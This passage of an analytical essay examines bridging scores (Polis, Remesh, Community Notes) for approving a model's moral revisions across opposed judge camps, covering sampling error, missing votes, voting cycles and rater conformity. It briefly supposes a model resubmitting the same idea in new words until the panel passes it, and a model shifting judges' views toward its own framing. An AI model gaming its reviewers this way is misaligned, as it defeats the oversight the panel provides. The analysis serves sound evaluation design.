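Remesh scores a revision by the lower of the two camps' approval rates, as Konya and colleagues did with the Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. The score rises only when approval rises in the camp that likes the revision least, whose approval is usually the stronger evidence. If the organiser sets the threshold at 0.5, this is the same as the cross-camp test, since the lower rate is above one half exactly when both are. The score's weakness is that it ignores any extra approval in the other camp. A revision approved by 60% of one camp and 95% of the other scores 0.60, the same as one approved by 60% of both.

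product = *a* × *b*

Polis ranks statements by multiplying the approval rates of all its groups. For two camps, the product is the chance that two judges, one drawn at random from each camp, both approve. Camps of 70 and 30 judges form 2,100 possible pairs. Both judges approve "ask the patient first" in 42 × 18 = 756 of these pairs, and "tell the family first" in 30 × 30 = 900. Each statement has 60 approvers, and for that total the number of approving pairs is highest when 30 come from each camp, even though that means every judge in the small camp and a minority of the large one.

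No threshold on the product of the camps' support rates gives the same results as the cross-camp test, because "tell the family first" scores 0.43 and fails the test, while "ask the patient first" scores 0.36 and passes. A threshold of 0.5 would guarantee majority support in both camps, but two camps with equal support would each need about 71% to reach it. Adding camps also lowers the product. If support is 60% in every camp, the product is 0.36 with two camps and 0.13 with four.

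*p*-mean = (*w* × *a*ᵖ + (1 − *w*) × *b*ᵖ)^(1/*p*)

This is a family of scores, one for each value of *p* up to 1. At *p* = 1 the score equals overall approval. As *p* falls, the lower of the two rates counts for more, and at minus infinity only the lower rate counts, which gives the Remesh score again. At *p* = 0 the formula takes the limiting value *a*ʷ × *b*¹⁻ʷ, a version of the product that weights each camp by its size. On the votes above, "always tell" still leads at *p* = 0, with 0.65 against 0.60 for "ask the patient first". Below about *p* = −0.56, "ask the patient first" leads. An organiser who picks *p* after seeing the votes can therefore choose which of these two policies wins.

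pairwise disagreement = 4 × *w*(1 − *w*) × *a* × *b*

If the panel is always divided the same way, this ranks revisions in the same order as the product, because the camp sizes do not change. The extra factor matters when the organiser compares different ways of dividing the panel. It is 1 when the camps are equal, 0.84 when they divide 70 to 30, and 0.36 when they divide 90 to 10, so approval across a very lopsided division adds little.

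Blair and colleagues show what this factor does with 30 approvers on each side. If the panel divides 70 to 30, all 40 disapprovers are in the larger group and the product is 0.43. If it divides 50 to 50, there are 20 disapprovers on each side and the product is 0.36. Pairwise disagreement is 0.36 in both cases because it depends only on how many approvers each group has. Blair and colleagues leave open which pattern of disapproval is worse, since some theorists of voting think a large united group should be able to veto a proposal. The cross-camp test is consistent with that view. The revision fails in the 70-to-30 case because most of the larger camp rejects it, and passes in the 50-to-50 case because 60% of each camp approves. The product is nevertheless higher in the case where the revision fails.

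In practice, the choice of formula may matter less than this suggests. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) scored statements from four Polis conversations by the lowest group's approval and reports that this score closely tracks the product. It also tracks a third score, *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), which is high whenever both groups answer alike. The third score would be a bad choice for revisions, because it gives "ask the patient first" 0.52 and gives 0.82 to a revision that nine in ten judges in each camp reject.

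The same study found no significant link between how ambiguous a statement is and how well it bridges. This slightly eases the worry that vague statements get agreement because each camp reads them its own way. But people write Polis statements to say what they think, and training a model on a panel's votes would push it more toward vague wording.

### Averaging over every division

To compute any of these scores, someone must first assign people to camps. Blair and colleagues think relying on a single division is the main weakness of both Polis and Remesh, and they propose using many. Every statement that people vote on divides them into those who approve of it and those who don't. The organiser picks one statement and finds the revision's approval rate among those who approve of the statement and among those who don't. The organiser then scores that pair of rates with one of the formulas,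 repeats this for each remaining statement, and averages the results.

For example, in a panel of six, judges 1 to 4 prefer the revision. Judges 1 and 5 agree with the sorting statement "a son may ask a doctor to keep a prognosis from his mother", and the other four disagree. One of the two who agree prefers the revision (50%), as do three of the four who disagree (75%). For this division, the lowest-group score is 0.5 and the product is 0.375. With 30 sorting statements, the final score is the average of 30 such numbers.

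Blair and colleagues prove that any score satisfying three conditions must be an average of this kind. First, swapping the voters' names must not change the score. Second, copying every voter the same number of times must not change it, so a panel of 1,000 and a panel of 100 with the same proportions get the same result. Third, if the organiser merges two lists of statements that the same people voted on, the merged score must be the average of the two separate scores, weighted by the length of each list. Blair and colleagues call the first two conditions extremely mild. The third is stronger, and they compare it to a condition used to derive the Shapley value in game theory.

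They also explain that the lowest-camp score and the product differ because each fits a different ideal of broad support. Under what they call proportionality, support is most evenly spread when the *rate* of approval is the same in every group, as when 42 of 70 people approve in one group and 18 of 30 in the other. Under connectivity, it is most evenly spread when the *number* of approvers is the same in every group, as with 30 and 30. Among formulas that respect proportionality, only the *p*-means, up to a constant multiplier, add up a separate contribution from each group, weighted by its size, and double when both approval rates double. Pairwise disagreement is the only formula, again up to a constant multiplier, that ranks statements as the product does for groups of any given size, does not depend on which group the disapprovers are in, and quadruples when two equal approval rates both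 double.

Once the organiser averages pairwise disagreement over all the divisions, the score equals, up to a constant, a sum over every pair of judges who approve the revision. Each pair adds the share of sorting statements on which the two judges voted differently. A revision therefore scores well if many judges approve it and those judges disagree on many of the sorting statements.

Proportionality is the better ideal for the cross-camp test. The rule depends on whether most of each camp sees an improvement, and a camp's size on the panel often reflects only how many people the organiser could recruit.

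Blair and colleagues tried the scores on surveys from the French presidential elections of 2002 and 2007, in which voters could approve as many candidates as they liked. In 2007 the centrist François Bayrou, whom 47% approved, came first on both of their averaged scores (pairwise disagreement and lowest-group). Their reconstruction of the Polis method, which sorts voters once into clusters and multiplies the clusters' approval rates, ranked him 11th out of 12. Laguiller, whose support was concentrated, came first. No votes were missing, so the low ranking came from the clusters the software happened to find, which put Bayrou at a disadvantage.

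The two averaged scores do not always rank the same candidate first. In 2002, Lionel Jospin, with 40% approval, came first on pairwise disagreement, while Jean-Pierre Chevènement, with 30% approval but a more mixed set of supporters, came first on the lowest-group score.

They also looked at a Polis conversation about Seattle's $15 minimum wage, with 339 voters and 54 statements. By the lowest-group score, the top statement was that no business should pay less than a livable wage. By pairwise disagreement, it was one that called the measure "a good if imperfect start" on inequality, which had the highest approval of the three winners (72%) and commits its supporters to little. By the Polis method, it was a worry that customers would pay more and go out less. The researchers only describe these results, since nobody knows which statement ought to have won.

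On a moral panel, averaging would take in a divide that the organiser forgot, such as the one between secular and religious judges on a panel sorted only by politics. But the average can still hide that divide. In the earlier example, the lowest-group score for "always tell" was 0.62 when politics divided the panel but 0.20 when religion did. If 25 of 30 sorting statements divide the panel roughly by politics and five roughly by religion, the averaged lowest-group score is (25 × 0.62 + 5 × 0.20) ÷ 30 = 0.55, which looks like a pass.

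The merging condition lets good results on one set of statements make up for bad results on another, which the cross-camp rule does not allow. It also lets whoever writes the statements control how much each topic counts. Ten differently worded statements about religion would lower the score, while a single one would barely change it.

So the average is more useful as a warning than as the test. The organiser can compute the lowest-group score for every division and look at the worst ones. If several related statements each produce a group that rejects the revision, he has probably missed a camp. A single bad division out of 30 may be noise, particularly if one side has only a handful of judges, and he can check it with new judges.

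### How Community Notes separates helpfulness from side-taking

X's Community Notes solves a harder version of the problem, in which nobody names the camps and each rater sees only a few of the millions of notes. Ratings run from 0 to 1, and "somewhat helpful" counts as 0.5. The core model predicts each one as a sum:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

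The overall mean is how people generally rate notes. The rater intercept is higher for people who find most notes helpful, so their praise raises a note's score less. The rater and the note each have a factor, which is a position on a line that runs through zero. The model predicts a higher rating when both are on the same side of zero, because the product of their factors is positive, and a lower one when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept, which is the note's score, is the approval that the other terms don't explain.

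Software chooses all these numbers together to minimize the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual ratings, plus a penalty for each number that is far from zero. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) gives the penalties as 0.15 times the square of each intercept and 0.03 times the square of each factor. An intercept therefore adds five times the penalty of a factor of the same size, so the software uses viewpoint to explain as much of the ratings as it can.

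For example, assume an overall mean of 0.5, raters at +1 on one side and −1 on the other, and rater intercepts of zero. If ten raters from the +1 side all find a note helpful, the model must fit ratings 0.5 above the mean. A note intercept of 0.5 would do this at a penalty of 0.15 × 0.5² = 0.0375, and a note factor of 0.5 would do it at a penalty of 0.03 × 0.5² = 0.0075. The lowest total penalty comes from mixing five parts factor with one part intercept, which gives the note an intercept of about 0.08. With equal penalties, the mix would be half and half, and the intercept would be 0.25.

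| Ten ratings | Note intercept | Note factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ten raters on one side, all "helpful" | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Nine on one side "helpful", one on the other "not helpful" | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Nine on one side and one on the other, all "helpful" | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Five on each side, all "helpful" | 0.49 | 0.00 |

Ten favourable ratings score 0.08 when they all come from one side and 0.49 when they come from both. In the middle rows, the result depends on a single rater on the far side. If she approves, her viewpoint cannot explain the approval, so the model has to raise the intercept. In practice the software also estimates the raters' positions, so a single rating would rarely have this much effect.

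A note generally qualifies for display when its intercept is at least 0.40, according to *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026). Its factor must also be between −0.5 and 0.5 (*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, 2025), so a note that appeals very strongly to one side stays hidden even with a high intercept. Once X displays a note, its score can fall to 0.39 before X stops displaying it. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found signs of this allowance. X had at some point displayed more than 90% of notes with final scores between 0.40 and 0.42, but fewer than half of those between 0.35 and 0.38.

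A note that does not qualify as "helpful" is either rated "not helpful" or left at "needs more ratings". *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the team that runs the system, puts the effective minimum for "helpful" status at about ten ratings. Among human-written notes that had at least ten ratings or had already received a verdict, 10.4% were helpful, 9.0% were not helpful, and the remaining four-fifths had no verdict.

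The live system uses more than the 0.40 threshold on the note intercept. It combines several versions of the model, for different topics and groups of raters, and filters out raters with poor records, as Andreou and Sirivianos describe. X also changes the system over time. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) mentions a new way of combining scores that X announced as a pilot in November 2025, after criticism that notes appeared too slowly. Still, the note intercept largely determines which notes are displayed. When Andreou and Sirivianos re-estimated it from public data, it ranked a displayed note above a rejected one 99.3% of the time.

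### What has to change for moral revisions

An organiser could treat judges as raters and revisions as notes. On the 70-to-30 panel, with the assumptions of the ten-rating example and a vote for the revision counting as 1, the intercepts come out as follows:

| Revision | Note intercept | Note factor |
|---|---|---|
| Always tell | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Ask the patient first | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Tell the family first unless the patient has objected | 0.21 | −0.29 |

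"Ask the patient first" is the only revision with a majority in both camps, yet it ties for last place. This happens because the intercept predicts the vote of an imaginary judge halfway between the camps. With camps at +1 and −1, the intercept is the average of the two approval rates minus the overall mean. "Always tell" has approval rates of 90% and 30%, and "ask the patient first" has 60% in each camp, so both average 60%. All three factors are well inside the limits of −0.5 and 0.5.

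Averaging across camps works for Community Notes because its threshold is high. With a mean of 0.5, an intercept of 0.40 requires the two camps to average 90%, so neither can be below 80%. At that threshold, an average and a lowest-camp score give much the same result. None of the three revisions comes near it. If the organiser lowered the threshold far enough for "ask the patient first" to pass, the other two would pass as well, so he cannot use the model with a lower threshold and has to check each camp's rate separately.

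The organiser would also have to stop the model from learning the judges' positions from the votes it scores. Community Notes estimates raters' positions and notes' scores together, which is sensible because it has more than a million raters and no other information about them. On a moral panel, this method would again make the camps depend on the verdict. The organiser can instead estimate each judge's position from the sorting questions, hold it fixed, and then fit only the terms for the revision. He should allow positions to vary along more than one dimension, since a single dimension can miss a second divide.

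In Community Notes, the model learns the overall mean from the data, so a note's score shows how it compares with the typical note. A revision instead has to beat the baseline. Suppose the loop has been producing poor revisions and only 30% of votes favour them. A revision that 45% of each camp prefers would then have an intercept of about 0.15 and look like a success, though most judges in both camps would rather keep the old position. Fixing the mean at 0.5, where a camp divides evenly between old and new, avoids this.

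The rater intercept is harder to judge. It would discount the votes of people who like nearly every change, and those votes carry less information. But if a pass is supposed to make the hospital's policy legitimate, the organiser would have to tell some relatives that their approval counted for less because they approve too easily. I expect few would accept that. A simpler defence is to include pairs in which the "revision" only paraphrases the baseline. If a camp prefers the paraphrase by a wide margin, its members are voting for novelty, and the organiser can treat their other votes with caution.

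Paraphrases also help set the threshold for passing a revision. Community Notes has some outside evidence that its threshold works. Miller, Baxter and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. A moral panel cannot get such a figure, but it can measure how often revisions that only paraphrase the original pass, and raise the threshold until that is rare. This limits false passes caused by noise, but it does not stop a bad revision that both camps like.

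Raising the bar also produces more false rejections. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* simulates notes whose true helpfulness was set in advance, and measures both the share of helpful notes that the algorithm failed to publish and the share of unpublished notes that were helpful. Andreou and Sirivianos, summarising this work, say that the algorithm suppressed a substantial share of helpful notes and that small coordinated groups could influence which notes appeared. Before the real vote, an organiser can run the same kind of simulation with invented judges and revisions to estimate how often the rule would reject a revision that deserves to pass.

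### A camp of 30

On the 70-to-30 panel, 18 of the 30 judges in the shielding camp preferred "ask the patient first". That is 60%, but another 30 people from the same camp would probably have given a different figure. The standard error of a proportion is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*:

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 30) = 0.089

In the smaller camp, 18 of 30 judges preferred the revision. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors, or 17.5 percentage points, each way, so the camp's true support could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 78%. If the camp were evenly split, 18 or more of its 30 judges would still prefer the revision 18% of the time. The result in the larger camp, 42 of 70, is more precise, but its interval of 49% to 71% also includes an even split. So the results don't reliably show majority support in either camp for the one revision that passes.

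To be reasonably sure of a majority, the organiser could set the bar so that an evenly split camp would reach it no more than 5% of the time. In a camp of 30, that means 20 votes. The 5% limit doesn't need to be stricter for two camps, because both must pass. If either camp is really split or opposed, it would have to reach its bar by luck, so the chance of a false pass from sampling is at most 5%. If both are evenly split and vote independently, the chance is about a quarter of 1%.

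This test wrongly rejects many revisions. A camp of 30 whose true support is 60% reaches the required 20 votes only about 29% of the time. A camp with that level of support needs about 150 judges for an 80% chance of passing. Because both camps must pass, two such camps of 150 would approve the revision only about 64% of the time.

Adding judges from the larger camp would not solve this. If the organiser of the 70-to-30 panel can recruit 100 more people, he should recruit most of them from the shielding camp, even if it makes up only 30% of the population. Over-representing a camp doesn't change the lowest-camp score, because that score uses each camp's own rate. It would change overall approval, so he would have to reweight the votes before quoting a figure for the whole public.

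Small camps also lower the lowest-camp score. If true support for a revision is 60% in both camps, the lower measured rate on the 70-to-30 panel will average about 56%, because at least one camp will usually measure below its true rate. On the earlier panel with ten camps of 20, the lowest rate would average about 43% with the same true support. Scores from panels with different numbers of camps are therefore not comparable.

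Polis handles small groups by adding one imaginary vote for and one against. Its approval rate for a group is (approvals + 1) ÷ (votes + 2), so three approvals out of three count as 0.80 instead of 1, and 18 out of 30 count as 0.59. This stops a tiny group from dominating the ranking. But it never moves a rate across one half, so it cannot turn a majority into a minority. Three approvals out of three still pass, even though three random voters from an evenly split camp would all approve one time in eight. The organiser still needs a minimum size for each camp and a third verdict, like X's "needs more ratings", for revisions whose approval-rate intervals include one half.

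All these intervals assume that the judges are a random draw from their camp. If half of a camp's members refuse to serve as judges, the intervals can still be narrow, but they will describe the opinion of the members who agreed to serve, which may differ from the whole camp's.

### Votes nobody cast

On most platforms, people vote on only some of the items. In the Seattle conversation, participants cast 15.7% of the possible votes, and the median for the Polis conversations in one public archive is 15.5%. Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement before it forms groups. Blair and colleagues instead calculate every approval rate from only the votes people cast.

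They compared the two approaches by hiding votes from the French election surveys and checking how well each score recovered the ranking from the complete data. When they hid votes at random, their averaged scores stayed close to the full ranking, while the Polis method got noticeably worse once fewer than half the votes were left. When they hid votes to imitate how Polis chooses which statements to show people, the Polis method's ranking was negatively correlated with the full ranking when few votes were left. They think this is probably because the Polis method depends on a single round of clustering, which becomes unreliable with so few votes.

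They also prove that their estimates become accurate as the panel grows, but the proof doesn't help in deciding how many people to recruit. For 30 statements, the panel size it gives as sufficient for an error below 0.1 with 95% confidence is about 46 million, even if everyone votes on every statement and each statement splits the panel in half. The researchers say that real platforms may be unable to reach their worst-case figures, and they rely on the experiments instead.

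Both the proof and the random version of the experiment assume that a person's decision to vote is unrelated to her opinion. This is doubtful for a question about a dying mother. Suppose that ten of the 30 judges in the shielding camp skip "ask the patient first" because they find it upsetting, and 15 of the other 20 prefer it to the baseline, so support among those who voted is 75%. If all ten who skipped would have rejected it, support in the whole camp is 50% and the revision fails. If all ten would have approved, support is 83%. Narrowing this range requires a guess about how the ten would have voted. The organiser can ask them again, or ask a few of them why they skipped. If he cannot reach them, he should publish the range along with the score.

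The simplest precaution is to have every judge vote on every revision, which is possible when the loop submits only a few at a time. Judges who see no difference between the texts have still voted, so they should stay in the count. In the earlier example, where 40% of a camp had no preference, leaving them out would raise the revision's support from 35% to 58%.

The result also depends on when the counting stops. Community Notes keeps counting, so a note's score changes as new ratings arrive. Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between December 2022 and mid-2024, and found that 30.2% later lost their helpful status. Notes drew many more ratings once they were visible. People with views like the author's tended to add support, while people with opposed views tended to vote against the note. If a hospital published each camp's running total, judges would probably react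 the same way and vote to defend their side. An organiser who could stop at any time would also be tempted to stop when the revision was ahead. The organiser should fix the number of votes in advance, keep the totals hidden until voting ends, and count once.

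## Repeating the test over many revisions

A revision loop needs a new vote in every round. A procedure that is sound for one vote can fail over 40, because mistakes accumulate, the judges' opinions shift, and the model gets repeated chances to learn what the judges like.

### False passes add up

In the earlier invented example, both camps approve 5% of bad revisions. If the loop produces 40 bad revisions, about two will pass, and the chance that at least one passes is 87%. At the same rates, the loop would also produce about 13 good revisions, of which five would pass. The model would then adopt seven changes, and nobody would know which two were bad.

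The share of mistakes among the revisions that pass is no higher than before, but each mistake does more harm because the model bases its next drafts on the position it has just adopted. Suppose it wrongly adopts "tell the family first unless the patient has objected" in round five. In the next rounds, it may specify which relative counts as the family and how long the doctor should wait for an answer. The judges may be right to prefer each refinement to the previous version, even though the model should never have adopted the underlying position.

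Good proposals also become rarer as the loop continues. Early on, when the model's position has obvious faults, a quarter of its proposals may be good. Later, perhaps only one in 20 is. Of 100 proposals at that later stage, two of the five good ones and about five of the 95 bad ones would pass. At these acceptance rates, the loop adopts more bad changes than good ones once fewer than one proposal in nine is good. If a typical bad change harms the model's position as much as a typical good one improves it, the organiser should stop at that point.

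He will find it hard to see when that point has come. If the share of good proposals fell from 25% to 5%, the overall pass rate would fall from 14% to 7%. Over 40 votes, that would mean about three passes instead of five or six, a difference that could easily be chance. It is safer to set a maximum number of rounds at the start.

Some false passes happen by chance, depending on which judges the organiser drew. If one camp is evenly split on a revision and the other firmly supports it, the revision will pass one time in 20 when the bar is set at the usual 5%. A model that keeps resubmitting the same idea in new words then has a 40% chance of getting it through within ten attempts. To keep the risk of any such pass below 5% over 40 rounds, a camp of 30 would have to give a revision 24 votes instead of 20. A camp whose true support is 60% would reach 24 votes less than 2% of the time, so the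 loop would almost stop.

A second vote has a smaller downside. The organiser puts each revision that passes to a new panel and adopts it only if it passes again. The evenly split camp then lets a revision through one time in 400. With camps of 150 and true support of 60% in both, the chance that a revision passes falls from 64% to 41%. This is a real loss, but the loop can still work. A second vote won't catch a mistake that both camps share, because such a revision will pass however many votes are held.

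### Approval in a circle

Even if every vote measures the camps' opinions perfectly, a series of approved revisions can end up back where it started. This can happen because majorities can prefer one option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, even when every voter ranks the options consistently, as the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century.

Call "ask the patient first" X, "leave it to the doctor" Y, and "tell the family first unless the patient has objected" Z. Suppose each camp divides into equal thirds:

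| Share of each camp | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | X | Y | Z |
| One third | Y | Z | X |
| One third | Z | X | Y |

All three rankings make sense. The first group trusts the patient, then the professional. The second wants a professional to decide and would rather not burden the patient with a question. The third trusts the people closest to the decision, starting with the family, and puts the doctor last.

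The hospital starts at Y. In round one the model proposes X, and the first and third groups approve. In round two it proposes Z, and the second and third groups approve. In round three it proposes Y, and the first and second groups approve. Each revision wins approval from two thirds of both camps, but the hospital ends up back at Y.

This can happen even when the camps differ. Each step loses only one group's votes, so it wins a majority in both camps as long as no group makes up half or more of its camp. For example, one camp could divide 45, 35 and 20 percent and the other 20, 40 and 40 percent. These camps could still disagree sharply about whether a son may ask a doctor to keep a prognosis from his mother.

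If "better than" is transitive, like "taller than", as most philosophers assume, three changes that bring a model back to its starting point cannot all be improvements. At least one of the passes was false, even though nobody misread a text and the sample was perfect. An organiser who treated each pass as separate evidence of improvement would have multiplied the odds in the model's favour three times, even though it ended where it started.

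The loop can also end at a position that every judge ranks below the starting one. Let W be "leave it to the doctor, who must wait a week before saying anything", which every judge ranks just below the starting position, Y. If the model proposes W instead of Y in round three, W passes with two thirds of each camp, because the first and second groups prefer it to Z.

| Round | Change | Support in each camp, against the previous position | Support in each camp, against the starting position |
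|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y to X | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | X to Z | 67% | 33% |
| 3 | Z to W | 67% | 0% |

The last column gives the remedy, which is for the judges to compare each revision with both the starting position and the previous one, and to pass it only if each camp prefers it to both. This would have stopped the loop in round two. Comparing only with the starting position isn't enough, because a revision can improve on a poor starting position and still be worse than the model's current one.

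Even with both comparisons required, the model can cycle through X, Y and Z forever if all three beat a worse starting position. The organiser can prevent this by comparing each revision with every position the model has held. Seven adopted changes would take 28 comparisons, though a judge who ranks a handful of texts makes several at once. Requiring a larger majority helps only partly. A judge with a consistent ranking must vote against at least one step of any cycle, so average support in a three-step cycle cannot exceed two thirds, but a four-step cycle can have three quarters of the votes at every step.

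Such circles seem fairly rare in real elections with a few candidates, but a loop is more likely to run into one because it tries many options in a row and always keeps the latest winner.

### What happens to the raters

So far the judges' rankings have been held fixed. Real judges change their minds over months of voting, and Community Notes has the best records of this under a bridging rule.

On 28 February 2022 the system replaced majority vote, under which a note needed about 84% favourable ratings, with its bridging formula. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares English-language notes from the eight months before the change and the seven months after it, fitting the same rating model to both periods. Before the change, raters' positions formed two distinct clusters. Afterwards the two clusters remained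 but became less distinct month by month.

They also looked at how raters judged one another's notes, without using the model. They recorded a friendly or hostile link for each pair in which one person had clearly tended to approve or reject the other's notes. A measure called alignment shows how neatly these links divide people into two opposed blocs, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is a perfect division. Alignment fell from 0.740 to 0.649, while the share of hostile links rose from 32% to 39%. People disagreed more often, but less of their disagreement followed the old division between the blocs.

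The number of raters doubled between the two periods, so newcomers might explain these changes. But among people who rated in both periods, Bertani and colleagues still found a significant, though somewhat smaller, shift toward the middle. These raters had also become slightly more reluctant to call notes helpful. To see whether the notes had improved, the researchers had ten outsiders judge each of 160 notes. The later notes scored 28.8 on average and the earlier ones 15.5, but a gap that size could be due to chance.

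The paper's title credits the algorithm with reducing polarisation, but the researchers correctly write in the text that observational data cannot establish the cause. They did not check whether the topics changed, and raters may look less partisan simply because they see fewer notes about elections. Their tentative explanation for the hostile links is also doubtful. They point out that new contributors earn the right to write notes by matching the final verdicts, and that rejecting a note is the easy way to do so. But X introduced that rule in September 2022, when their second period was nearly over.

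*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines the September rule. Under this rule, a rater's score rises when her rating matches the status a note eventually receives and falls when it doesn't, and she needs a high enough score to write notes. The researchers estimated raters' positions from June 2022 to May 2023 and compared the periods before and after 1 October. The smaller cluster of raters shrank from 41.6% to 36.2% of the total, and its average distance from the centre fell from 0.52 to 0.41. People who had been rating before October moved more than newcomers. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between how well a note fitted a rater's viewpoint and how she rated it fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

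Raters in the smaller cluster also avoided controversial notes. Their share of ratings on these notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to everyone else's, as one would expect if they could earn points more safely elsewhere. On a moral panel, such avoidance may do more harm than the shift in positions, because the judges who stay away would have cast the most informative votes.

Alimohammadi and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model in which a rater reports a mixture of two things:

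reported rating = ρ × (her own opinion) + (1 − ρ) × (the verdict she expects)

The weight ρ lies between 0 and 1, and they assume it is lower for controversial notes, where disagreeing with the verdict is riskier. If ρ is 1, everyone reports her own opinion, and the Community Notes formula recovers a note's true helpfulness given enough raters and notes. If a rater privately gives a note 0.2, expects a verdict of 0.8 and has a ρ of 0.5, she reports 0.5. The formula then counts part of the expected verdict as independent support.

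Their evidence is observational too. The criteria for "helpful" loosened at about the same time, and Twitter changed owners in late October 2022, which surely affected who took part and how they behaved. Still, the mechanism is clear enough to act on. The pressure to conform comes from scoring raters by whether they match the outcome. The bridging formula does not require such scoring, so an organiser can avoid it by paying every judge the same and never dropping anyone for being in the minority.

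Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how predictable they are, given their viewpoint, so that a steady dissenter keeps her influence. In Community Notes data, this reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7%. The method suits a moral panel less well, because a judge who rejects every revision is perfectly predictable and would get a very large weight, although her votes carry no information about which revisions are good. Giving each judge one vote is simpler and easier to defend.

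Knowing the result can also drive people apart. Chuai and colleagues found that nearly a third of displayed notes later lose their helpful status, after new ratings arrive that split along the usual lines. As soon as X displayed a note, ratings rose by 90% for notes that later disappeared and by 17% for notes that lasted. Raters who usually disagreed with the note's author supplied only 8% of the ratings around the time of display. Yet when the researchers removed those raters' later ratings and ran the algorithm again, the scores of the vanished notes rose more than those of any other group. The researchers blame partisan behaviour, partly because these raters also marked down notes that cited reliable sources. However, the late objections may sometimes have been valid, and the data do not distinguish valid objections from partisan ones.

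Revisions that a hospital announces could lose support in the same way. Suppose, using the Community Notes figure only for illustration, that each adopted revision has a 30% chance of later losing one camp's approval. The chance that seven adopted revisions would all still pass is then about 8%. The model would be building on positions that the panel no longer supports, and only a new vote on the old revisions would show it.

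### When the camps come closer

If camp B in the earlier example moved halfway toward camp A, it would accept 65% of good revisions and 30% of bad ones, instead of 50% and 10%. If the camps still judge independently, the overall pass rate rises from 14% to 24%, but the chance that a passing revision is good falls from 73% to 54%. Of every 40 bad revisions, six now pass instead of two.

The camps may have come closer for a good reason. For example, the hospital may have asked patients first for a year and found that most wanted to know and few panicked. If some families in the shielding camp changed their minds as a result, their approval of the policy now rests on better information. But both camps are relying on evidence from the same year at the same hospital. If that evidence is misleading, perhaps because staff only asked patients who seemed calm, it will mislead both. So convergence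 weakens the next vote as a test even when it comes from learning, and the organiser has to find people who still disagree, or a different line of disagreement.

He still needs to know which kind of convergence he has, because it affects how much he should trust the changes already adopted. He can check by recruiting people from the same populations who have never served on the panel. If veterans of the shielding camp have changed their views and newcomers who share their background have not, sitting on the panel caused the change. If both groups have changed their views, the cause lies outside the panel, in the hospital's experience or in general fashion.

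That comparison doesn't show whether the veterans learned something on the panel or gave way. The organiser can ask them why they changed their minds, then give newcomers from their own camp a neutral summary of the reason. If the newcomers find it persuasive, the veterans probably learned something that others can check. If the veterans can only say that everyone seemed to prefer asking, they conformed. Pressure is also a more likely explanation than argument when the smaller camp does nearly all the moving, as in the Community Notes data after September 2022, because there is no reason to expect the larger camp to be right most of the time.

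The most troublesome case is when both camps move toward the model. Judges who read its prose every month, and perhaps use the same chatbot at home, may adopt its framing of the question. The camps then agree because the system under test has influenced them both, much as the followers of Goldman's guru agree because they all listen to him. Adding new judges won't reveal this if they use the chatbot too. The organiser could ask new judges how often they use it, and compare light users with heavy ones in each camp.

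Camps may also appear to converge because the most committed judges stop taking part. The organiser can check this by following the same judges over time, as both Community Notes studies did for some of their raters.

### Writing for the panel

The model can adapt to the judges as they change, and this is already routine on X. According to Miller and colleagues, the company's own AI writer produced 41% of the notes proposed in June 2026 and 52% of those rated helpful. One of its models was specially trained on what raters had found helpful. Each model writes up to three drafts, and a program that predicts approval picks the best. Another customised model then rejects drafts that are unlikely to pass, and a further check compares each draft with the 100 latest successes and the 100 latest failures.

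In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, outside researchers Li and Bakker (2026) tested their own system of this kind live on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It wrote 1,614 notes, labelled as AI-written, which they compared with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same posts. To suit a divided audience, they told the system to look for sources from across the political spectrum and filtered out opinionated phrasing.

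Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all gave the AI notes higher ratings on average. On a scale from 0 to 1, after adjusting for differences between individual raters and notes, the gain was about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters but 0.01 among right-leaning raters, who also gave the lowest ratings. The AI notes did clearly better when ratings were averaged over everybody, but hardly better on a lowest-camp score, which is the comparison that matters for the cross-camp test.

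X nevertheless published a smaller share of the AI notes, 13.07% against 18.02% of the human ones. This is not a fair comparison either, because an AI writer could only start once enough users had flagged a post. On posts with both kinds of note, two thirds of the human notes came first, and the typical AI note got 22 ratings while the typical human one got 51. The scoring formula pulls the scores of notes with few ratings toward zero, so Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18), and a few more of them would have been published, though the difference in publication could be chance. When the same person rated both an AI note and a human one on the same post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note got the higher rating in 54% of the rest.

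Raters who explained their marks tended to find the AI notes better sourced and less argumentative. They were also more likely to say that the note wasn't needed (36.6% against 25.7%), often because it corrected a joke. A moral loop could fail in the same way by producing polite, well-supported revisions to advice that had nothing wrong with it. A judge comparing two texts can easily prefer the more polished one without thinking that anything needed to change.

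The closest real case to a revision loop is Collaborative Notes, a feature X added in February 2026. X's model, Grok, drafts a note, people rate it and suggest changes, and Grok writes another version. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) analysed all 19,146 versions written up to early May. Both the last version and the best one scored higher than the first on average, and notes with more versions gained more, though scores usually went down as well as up along the way.

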